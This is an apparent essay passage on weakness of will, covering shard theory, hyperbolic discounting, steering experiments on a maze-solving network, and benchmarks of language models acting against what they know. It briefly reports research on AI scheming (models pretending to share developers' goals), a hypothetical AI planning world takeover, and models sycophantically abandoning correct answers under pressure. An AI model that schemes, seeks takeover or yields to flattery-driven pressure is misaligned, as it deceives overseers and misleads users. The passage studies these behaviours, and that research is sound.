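This is close to what Eby wanted, but it doesn't settle whether Eric's avoidance of people is a trained response or something more like an agent. Shard theory allows for either, so it needs a way to predict which kind of shard he has.

### The sweets aisle and the extra five dollars

Pope and Turner describe a shopper who stays out of the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. Shard theory can explain this if seeing sweets activates his sweets shard far more strongly than thinking about them does. At the supermarket door, the shards that can plan still control where he goes, and they steer him away from the aisle, where the sweets shard would probably outweigh them. The detour would be odd if he were maximizing one utility function over sweets, health and money, because walking past the sweets wouldn't change whether he bought them.

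Udell gives the same explanation for why a drinker might alternate between binges and carefully avoiding the bar. He also imagines a student who turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more egotistical. The shards currently in control avoid experiences that would strengthen a competing shard. Udell thinks this is also why most people never try heroin. Their avoidance would be puzzling if people simply sought as much reward as possible.

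LessWrong's reference page *Shard Theory* lists akrasia among the things that bargaining between shards might explain. If the shopper acts akratically at all, he does so when he puts the chocolate in his basket, not when he avoids the aisle. If seeing the chocolate has deactivated his other shards, he no longer judges that he should leave it, and the case fails the timing test much as Aristotle's did. If the other shards are still active but outweighed, he can judge against what he is doing while he does it. The second description seems more natural, because strengthening one shard needn't deactivate the rest. But the theory doesn't specify which shards make up a person's judgment.

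In Pope and Turner's other example, many people would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but the same people may well choose $505 in a year and a day over $500 in a year. Yet after a year, the second choice will be the same as the first.

The standard explanation comes from the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who argued that people discount the future hyperbolically:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay, k measures impatience, and V is what the delayed amount is worth to the person now. If k is 0.02 per day, $505 tomorrow is worth 505/1.02, or $495.10, so the person takes $500 today. If both payments are delayed by another year, the $500 is worth 500/8.30, or $60.24, and the $505 is worth 505/8.32, or $60.70, so the person prefers to wait for the $505. The table compares this with a constant discount rate, set so that both rules treat today's choice the same way.

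| Choice | Hyperbolic | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| $500 today | $500.00 | $500.00 |
| $505 tomorrow | $495.10 | $495.10 |
| $500 in 365 days | $60.24 | $0.363 |
| $505 in 366 days | $60.70 | $0.359 |

A constant discount rate can't produce the reversal. Each day of delay multiplies the value by the same factor, d, so $500 in D days is worth 500 × d^D, and $505 a day later is worth 505 × d^(D+1). Dividing the second by the first gives 1.01 × d, which doesn't depend on D, so someone who prefers the $500 today must also prefer it a year ahead. Under the hyperbolic rule, an extra day matters a lot when the money is close and hardly at all when it is far off. With k = 0.02, the two options are worth the same when the first is 50 days away.

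The formula has no term for the person's judgment, so it can't distinguish akrasia from a simple change of mind.

Pope and Turner regard hyperbolic discounting as a curve that fits people's choices without describing what produces them. In their account, money within reach activates shards that money a year away doesn't, just as visible sweets activate shards that hidden ones don't. They admit that they lack a full explanation. Shard theory also doesn't predict when someone's preference will switch, which Ainslie's formula does once k is known.

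Pigeons reverse their preferences too, and Pope and Turner acknowledge that a pigeon experiment conflicts with their account. In a 1981 study by Ainslie and Richard Herrnstein, pigeons chose between a small helping of grain and a larger one that came a few seconds later. They took the small helping when it was almost immediate but switched to the larger one when both were further off. Only the delays changed, so it's hard to see what would have activated a different shard. A shard theorist could count the delay itself as part of the context, but this comes close to restating Ainslie's formula.

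### The maze network

Shard theory is easier to test in artificial networks, because researchers can look inside them and change what they find. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes toward a piece of cheese. Turner supervised the project. Other researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning, with the cheese always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right instead.

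The team looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse reaches a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. Always guessing that the mouse would go to the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model raised this to 82.4 percent using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line.

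The last of these is the most interesting. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the team controlled for the number of steps. The mouse can't walk through walls, so a system that only sought the cheese by the quickest route should count steps and ignore straight-line distance. Turner had used shard theory to predict this effect before the project began. The result resembles the sweets aisle, where a person's choice depends on seeing the sweets as well as on how much trouble they are to get.

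The team then examined a layer about halfway through the network, whose 32,768 numbers, called activations, are arranged in 128 grids. The researchers picked out by eye eleven grids that seemed to track the cheese. To check, they replaced the contents of those grids with values from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was somewhere else.

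They could also steer the mouse. Setting one activation to a high value often sent it toward the corresponding part of the maze, though some places were hard to target. Changing all eleven grids worked slightly better, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other cheese-related machinery that the team didn't find. In another experiment, they recorded the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted it as the mouse moved around. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference didn't make it more likely to. A similar edit drew the mouse toward the top right, and the two edits didn't interfere with each other when combined.

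This is good evidence that one network can have several goals whose influence depends on the situation, but weaker evidence that the team found the goals themselves. The eleven grids may only register where the cheese is, and Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Subtracting it would then be like keeping the shopper out of the aisle, which changes what he buys but leaves his sweets shard intact. The network also makes no judgment about which goal is better, so a mouse that passes the cheese isn't weak-willed.

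A test from June 2025 gave a more mixed result. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a network with about 5 million weights, trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. The game's many interdependent tasks might encourage planning. The researcher first looked for activations that encoded the agent's next goal. Simple predictors given the activations did well, but no better than predictors given the game screen's contents, and attempts to steer the agent using the activation-based predictors failed.

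Changing the weights was more successful. The researcher gave copies of the agent further training with a reward for a single task, such as killing cows or making torches, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy at the new task. Transplanting weights for two tasks usually made the agent pursue both. The researcher thought the transplanted weights probably encoded immediate associations, like shards, and found no general-purpose planning that could be redirected to a new goal. The extra training may have created some of these associations, so the experiment is better evidence that a network can hold separate, shard-like habits than that ordinary training had produced them.

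### Objections

Chan's main complaint was that nobody had defined a shard precisely enough to find one. Even given a complete description of an agent, the theory has no procedure for listing its shards or for weighing and combining their bids. Chan suggested looking for shards in small trained agents, and Mini and colleagues did this with one of the networks he had in mind. But they chose their eleven grids by eye, so his complaint still seems right. Without a definition, it is too easy to posit a shard for any behavior, which was Eby's objection to subagents.

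Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued that the heritability of human values contradicts shard theory, in which values come from each person's history of reinforcement. Studies of twins and other relatives find that genetic differences account for a good part of the variation in many values, including political and religious ones.

Turner answered a similar point by arguing that a trait can be heritable without being wired in. Mathematical ability is heritable, but presumably no gene encodes algebra. Genes might affect how quickly certain brain regions learn. They might also make some rewards stronger than others, so that two babies given the same juice develop different juice shards. This seems to me a good reply to the claim that heritability refutes the theory. But if inherited differences in learning and reward matter a lot, knowing someone's experiences won't be enough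 to predict their values.

Udell also points out that people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, and may realize years later that something they did was wrong, without any fresh punishment. The reward circuits are too simple to detect such a realization, so it's unclear how it could change a person's shards. This matters for akrasia because Aristotle thought regret made the akratic person curable.

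Shard theorists also expect shards that can plan to gain control over time. A shard for health can steer someone away from the sweet shop, but a shard for sweets that only responds to what is in view can't plan a visit. The sweets shard then gets less reinforcement, while the health shard keeps getting more. Chan illustrates this with a toy model in which each shard has a score, and the agent follows it with a probability proportional to e raised to that score. If two shards have equal scores, the agent follows each half the time. If the health shard's score then rises by 3 while the sweets shard's stays the same, the agent follows the sweets shard only about 5 percent of the time.

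If this explanation alone were enough, akrasia should fade as people get older and better at planning. Like Haas's account, it doesn't fit people who keep breaking the same diet. They may do so partly because every lapse reinforces the sweets shard. Another reason is that avoidance stops a shard from growing but doesn't weaken it, so a man who has stayed out of the aisle for five years may do no better when he next walks down it.

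Udell hopes that even imperfect training could give an AI some shards for human values, and that these would bargain with its stranger shards. He thinks that with perfect bargaining, the AI would act roughly as if it were maximizing one blended utility function, with some terms from human values. But if the human-value shards are mostly reflexes and the strange ones can plan, the weight on human values could shrink toward zero.

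### Whose preferences an AI should learn

In many proposals for aligning AI, a system learns what people want by observing their choices or asking them questions. If their choices and answers depend on which part of a person is active, it isn't clear what the system should learn. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), Jan Kulveit distinguishes four possible meanings of aligning an AI with such a person. Suppose the shopper has an AI assistant that orders his groceries.

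1. The assistant could go by what he chooses or approves of, without asking him anything. It sees him buy chocolate and orders more, so it learns which part of him won but nothing about the conflict.
2. It could also ask him questions. "Would you like some chocolate?" at ten at night will get a different answer from "How do you want to eat this month?" on a Sunday morning. The assistant can largely decide which part of him replies.
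3. It could model the whole person, including how his parts reach decisions. Kulveit's worry is that if the assistant then gives this model more thinking power than he has, some parts may benefit more than others and upset the balance between them.
4. It could simply try to do what he wants and work out for itself what that means. It might settle on one part of him whose wishes are consistent with its doing so, but there may be several such parts.

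The first two can be hard to tell apart, because an assistant that learns from his reactions can act to provoke a reaction from the part of him that is easiest to please.

The assistant would be right to follow the shopper's better judgment about the chocolate, but that rule can fail in other cases. Kulveit points out that the part of the mind that talks and justifies itself is also the part most concerned with social rules. An AI that listened only to this part might learn a society's norms and miss much of what the person cares about, as an assistant would if it followed Huckleberry Finn's better judgment and helped him turn Jim in.

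A commenter on Kulveit's post was more optimistic. If the mind is a collection of agents, each with its own utility function, the commenter argued, then aligning an AI with it is "not too hard", as long as someone can find a fair way to divide the benefits among them. The AI would serve every agent to some degree, and Kulveit agrees that the agents should have some wishes in common, such as not dying horribly.

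This reply works better for subagents than for shards. A shard that only makes someone reach for chocolate when he sees it has no utility function, so it's unclear what its fair share would be. The assistant could leave out such shards and bargain only with the parts that can plan. But Huck's affection for Jim might be such a shard, and if the assistant left it out, it would again side with Huck's judgment.

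## Weakness of will in AI systems: predictions and tests

The shopper's AI assistant might have conflicting parts of its own, as the blogger Scott Alexander predicted in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. In his account, training first gives an AI reflexes, which are quick tricks that work for the task. If a planning module develops later, it will start out worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system will learn to rely mainly on the reflexes. More training should shift control to the planner as it improves, but the shift may be incomplete when training ends. The AI could then work out the better action and still take a worse one. Alexander based this on a story about human willpower that he wasn't sure was true. He expected AIs to become single-minded eventually, but thought weak-willed ones might come first.

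Sotala made a related prediction in December 2023, when he partly agreed with an argument that any sufficiently complex mind will have too much internal conflict to pursue one goal. His main concern was how a mind decides which part gets control. Suppose an AI planning to take over the world puts its nanotechnology subsystem in charge, and the subsystem keeps working on theoretical details that no longer matter to the plan. If the other subsystems can't change the priorities, they can't stop it. If they can, each has an incentive to seize control of the priorities to stay in charge. The right balance between these risks depends on the environment, so simulations may not help much in finding it. Evolution has been adjusting this balance in humans for a very long time, and some people still achieve almost none of their goals.

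Sotala therefore thought that the first superintelligent AI would probably fail at anything as complex as taking over the world, but he didn't find this very reassuring. Therapy and some kinds of meditation can make a person much more unified, and a designer could build similar effects into an AI. Some human inconsistency also comes from social pressure, since people hide traits that others punish but still want to express them. Training an AI for a single goal would create no such pressure, though training a chatbot to give everyone acceptable answers might. Sotala expected that if enough developers tried, one of them would build an AI far more unified than any person.

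A commenter replied that an AI can be dangerous without maximizing anything if it pursues a bad goal more competently than people can resist, and that developers will be working to make it competent. Sotala accepted that internal division wouldn't remove the risk, and said he had understood the original argument as one against sudden takeover by a single AI. The commenter seems right, since divided people and companies still get a lot done. Weakness of will could even make an AI more dangerous, if its considered judgment is to leave people alone but its reflexes lead it to harm them.

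### Correct answers under temptation

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, suggests that some apparent scheming by AI systems, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, is weakness of will. Yang asked 11 language models whether scheming was the best course of action, all things considered. All 11 rejected it, although earlier tests had found scheming-like behavior in some of them. This is weak evidence of akrasia, because a model can reject scheming in general without recognizing that a particular action is scheming. Similarly, a man in Aristotle's example knows that dry food is good for him but not that the food in front of him is dry.

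Yang's Akrasia Benchmark is more controlled. It has 132 questions with known answers, including capitals, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and it puts each question in four ways:

1. The baseline version asks plainly for, say, the capital of France.
2. The synonym version rewords the question.
3. The temporal version repeats the question after a filler passage of about 250 tokens, or roughly 200 words.
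4. The temptation version adds pressure towards a wrong answer. It may say that many people think it's London, offer a decoy among multiple-choice answers, or ask "It's not Paris, is it?"

Yang counts only questions that the model gets right at baseline, so that ignorance isn't mistaken for weakness of will. The second and third versions check whether the model is just erratic or easily distracted. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct, and the ranges cover four ways of generating the answers.

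| Model | Reworded | Delayed | Tempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100 | 98–100 | 96–97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 99 | 83–88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 99 | 94–96 |

All three are small models that were already old when Yang published. Yang calls the method "way too simplistic" and the questions too easy. In further tests on models of up to 405 billion parameters, larger models resisted social pressure better but did slightly worse on questions like "It's not Paris, is it?" Models have yielded more often in other tests. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a Llama model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in 23 to 32 percent of trials, and a GPT model did so in 17 to 19 percent.

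It's doubtful that any of this is akrasia. The benchmark records what the model answers before and during the temptation, but not whether it still considers the first answer correct when it gives the second. If "many people say it's London" makes the model consider London more likely, then its judgment has changed, and the case fails the timing test. Yang's description of the method also doesn't specify whether the model can see its baseline answer during the temptation. A better test would ask the model to give, in a single reply, both its answer and the answer it considers correct. The current results fit shard theory at least as well, since a change of context could bring out a different learned response without involving any judgment.

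### Correct reasoning, wrong action

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, came closer to a real test. They had language models play a game with several buttons, each giving random rewards around its own average. A good player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others. One standard algorithm scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often, then presses the button with the highest score.

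The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87 percent of the time. But even when its calculation was correct, it usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58 percent) rather than the one it had just identified (21 percent).

The model calculated and chose in the same response, so it had little opportunity to change its judgment in between. However, the researchers chose the algorithm, so the model may have been working out what the algorithm recommends without judging that to be best, like Hare's speaker who uses "ought" in inverted commas. It may also have been unable to do better, and Schmied and colleagues describe the gap between knowing and doing as an inability. But the model could name any button, and when the researchers made it try every button at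 the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm, which suggests that its difficulty was specific to untried buttons. Reinforcement learning also made smaller Gemma models explore more and choose better, which fits Alexander's view that enough training favors the planner.

Reasoning before acting narrows the gap too. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether models that correctly judge that they need a tool, such as a search engine, then use it. The measure is the percentage of cases in which a model judges correctly but acts wrongly, minus the percentage in which it judges wrongly but acts correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for one large Qwen3 model and 1.96 for the version that reasons first.

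Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a smaller improvement in a model moving around a grid, where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its activations, and the value it placed on each square from its moves. They then calculated how much value the model gave up with each move, given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The first figure is unreliable, because the estimated values predicted only 29 percent of those moves, and guessing among the four directions would predict 25 percent. Inferring what a system values from what it does also risks the same circularity as Sotala's model. Okcu and colleagues also give three simpler cases, in which the model reported that a direction was blocked and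 moved that way anyway. But the reports and the moves came from separate runs, so these cases don't settle the timing question either.

Newer and more capable models also fail to act well on what they know. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. The models had to infer problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier from noisy reports, and write down each week what they thought was going on. They named 84 to 88 percent of the problems, usually in the first week. Yet in the scenarios with long-lasting problems, they ran out of stock in 34 to 43 percent of the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. Two of the four models did worse overall than a simple rule that ignored every warning sign.

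Some of those shortages were hard to avoid. Deb and Krishnan point out that the worst weeks are both the easiest to notice and the hardest to get through, and that a shortage can result from an order placed weeks earlier. The models' written explanations also suggest misjudgment rather than akrasia. In one run, Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks and correctly diagnosed port congestion, but ordered nothing because it considered the 104 units in transit plenty, though many were stuck behind the port. DeepSeek made the opposite mistake over a two-week canal closure, ordering 80 units on top of 117 already in transit when weekly demand was about 20. Sonnet 5 knew what was wrong but misjudged what to do, and acted on that judgment. A test for akrasia needs the model's judgment of the action itself, so the button game is better evidence despite its age.

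### Inconsistent errors

If an AI has competing parts, its failures might vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split their error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average response is from the right one, and variance is how much its responses scatter. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose error comes entirely from variance.

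They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on tasks such as science questions and coding. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from scatter. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. (This doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced inconsistency in most cases. It was the attempts that happened to run long that scattered most.)

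Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This gives some support to Sotala's expectation that a powerful AI could be badly organized inside. Hägele and colleagues make an important exception for cases where developers train an AI towards the wrong goal, because improving the AI would not correct that error.

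Commenters on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on LessWrong, objected that the "incoherence" measure has little to do with whether a system reasons or acts coherently in the ordinary sense. One of the researchers agreed that the term had confused people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Critics also pointed out that developers are working hard to make AIs reliable over long tasks. The reply was that this work reduces total error but not necessarily the share that comes from scatter.

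The measure can give akratic behavior a low score and other behavior a high one. A man who breaks the same diet every night would score 0 because he fails consistently. Someone who guesses at random in a quiz would score high, even though he isn't acting against his own judgment.

### Keeping a belief one judges unjustified

People can also believe something while believing that their evidence doesn't justify it, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that an AI might do well to have such beliefs. Suppose an AI agent examines some software and correctly infers that it has a security hole. A reliable evaluator finds no particular mistake in the investigation but warns that investigations like it usually go wrong. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified accepts the warning, but the agent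 still believes the hole exists.

The obvious remedy is a veto that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects. Agolli thinks the best argument for deferring in this way comes from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. She argues that warnings are usually right, and that people can't normally tell which ones are misleading because they would have to be sensitive to mistakes they have failed to notice. Agolli replies that an AI might have this sensitivity, because the process that keeps or drops its conclusions might use an internal signal of good reasoning that its self-assessment can't access.

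Agolli illustrates this with 1,000 conclusions that each triggered a warning. Good reasoning produced 100 of them and bad reasoning 900. The agent gains a point for keeping a good conclusion, loses a point for keeping a bad one, and scores nothing for dropping either.

- If it always defers to the warning, it keeps nothing and scores 0.
- If it always keeps its conclusion, it scores 100 − 900 = −800.
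- If the signal accompanies 95 of the good conclusions and 45 of the bad ones, and the agent keeps only those, it scores 95 − 45 = +50.

More generally, let p be the proportion of warned conclusions that are good. Following the signal beats deferring if the signal is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely to accompany a good conclusion as a bad one. Here p is 0.1, so the threshold is 9. The signal accompanies 95 percent of good conclusions and 5 percent of bad ones, so the ratio is 19, which is above the threshold.

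Now suppose that the self-assessment has information of its own, from a fallible check of the reasoning.

| Signal present | Check favorable | Good | Bad | Outcome without a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 38 | 1 | Kept and approved |
| Yes | No | 57 | 44 | Kept but rejected |
| No | Yes | 2 | 19 | Dropped |
| No | No | 3 | 836 | Dropped |

The self-assessment depends only on the check. When the check is favorable, 40 of 60 conclusions are good, so the self-assessment approves them. Otherwise only 60 of 940 are good, so it rejects them. This leaves the agent akratic about the 101 conclusions in the second row. A veto would remove all of them, and the score would fall from 50 to 38 − 1 = 37. The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions but wrong about 57 of the 101 that the veto would remove. Its overall accuracy is a poor predictor of its accuracy on those 101,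 because these are the cases where the signal disagrees with it.

The self-assessment's rejections are still useful for deciding which conclusions to check. Suppose the agent can find out whether a conclusion is good before reporting it, but loses 0.2 points for each check, and reports are scored as before. Checking first raises the average score from 0.13 to 0.36 for the 101 rejected conclusions, but lowers it from 0.95 to 0.77 for the 39 approved ones. So the agent should check only the rejected ones.

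In other cases the veto is right. An auditing agent might conclude that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share a number, although the numbers in that ledger aren't unique. If its self-assessment objects, the agent should drop the conclusion. The conflict looks the same whether the veto is right or wrong, so Agolli thinks developers need evidence about which process does better when the two disagree. Rewarding the agent for making them agree could train the self-assessment to approve everything.

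The figures are invented, and Agolli says nobody has shown that any current AI works like this. Researchers can detect a model's wrong answers from its activations better than the model can when asked (in one comparison, the activation method scored 0.85 and the model scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance). But bad reasoning can still produce a correct answer, and no study has measured a signal of good reasoning. Nor has anyone shown that such a signal guides what a model keeps after a credible warning but is unavailable when the model assesses itself.

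It's also unclear whether the belief and the self-assessment would belong to one agent. Contradictory answers to two prompts wouldn't show that they do. Agolli requires the agent to use the belief as a premise in further reasoning and to act on it, and the negative judgment to affect how the agent reports the belief and whether it asks for checks. Agolli also proposes changing the signal and the evaluator's record separately, to see whether each affects only one attitude. That would show that the attitudes have separate grounds, but two separate agents would give the same result. The first requirements therefore matter more. Agolli's advice to developers applies whether there is one agent or two. Models that abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back don't qualify, because they have given up the belief, and the same is probably true of most of the lapses in Yang's benchmark.

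The philosopher Nomy Arpaly had already made a similar case about action. *acting rationally* (2019), a blog post on Arpaly's argument, describes Emily, a chemistry PhD student who feels dissatisfied and unmotivated but judges that she should continue. If her dissatisfaction is a response to good reasons for leaving that she has overlooked, it may be more rational for her to quit than to stay, though quitting might still be slightly irrational. In a passage quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), Arpaly writes that following one's best judgment can be "significantly irrational" where acting akratically would be "only trivially so". Emily's dissatisfaction plays the same role as Agolli's signal, and so does Huckleberry Finn's affection for Jim.

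Arpaly doesn't advise people to act against their best judgment, and Emily couldn't really follow such advice. If she came to trust her dissatisfaction, her best judgment would be to leave, and leaving would no longer be akratic. Agolli's advice avoids this problem because it is for developers, who can measure the signal's reliability from outside the agent. Their best option would be to give the self-assessment access to the signal while preserving its own checks. In the example, the agent would then keep the same 140 conclusions without judging any of them unjustified.
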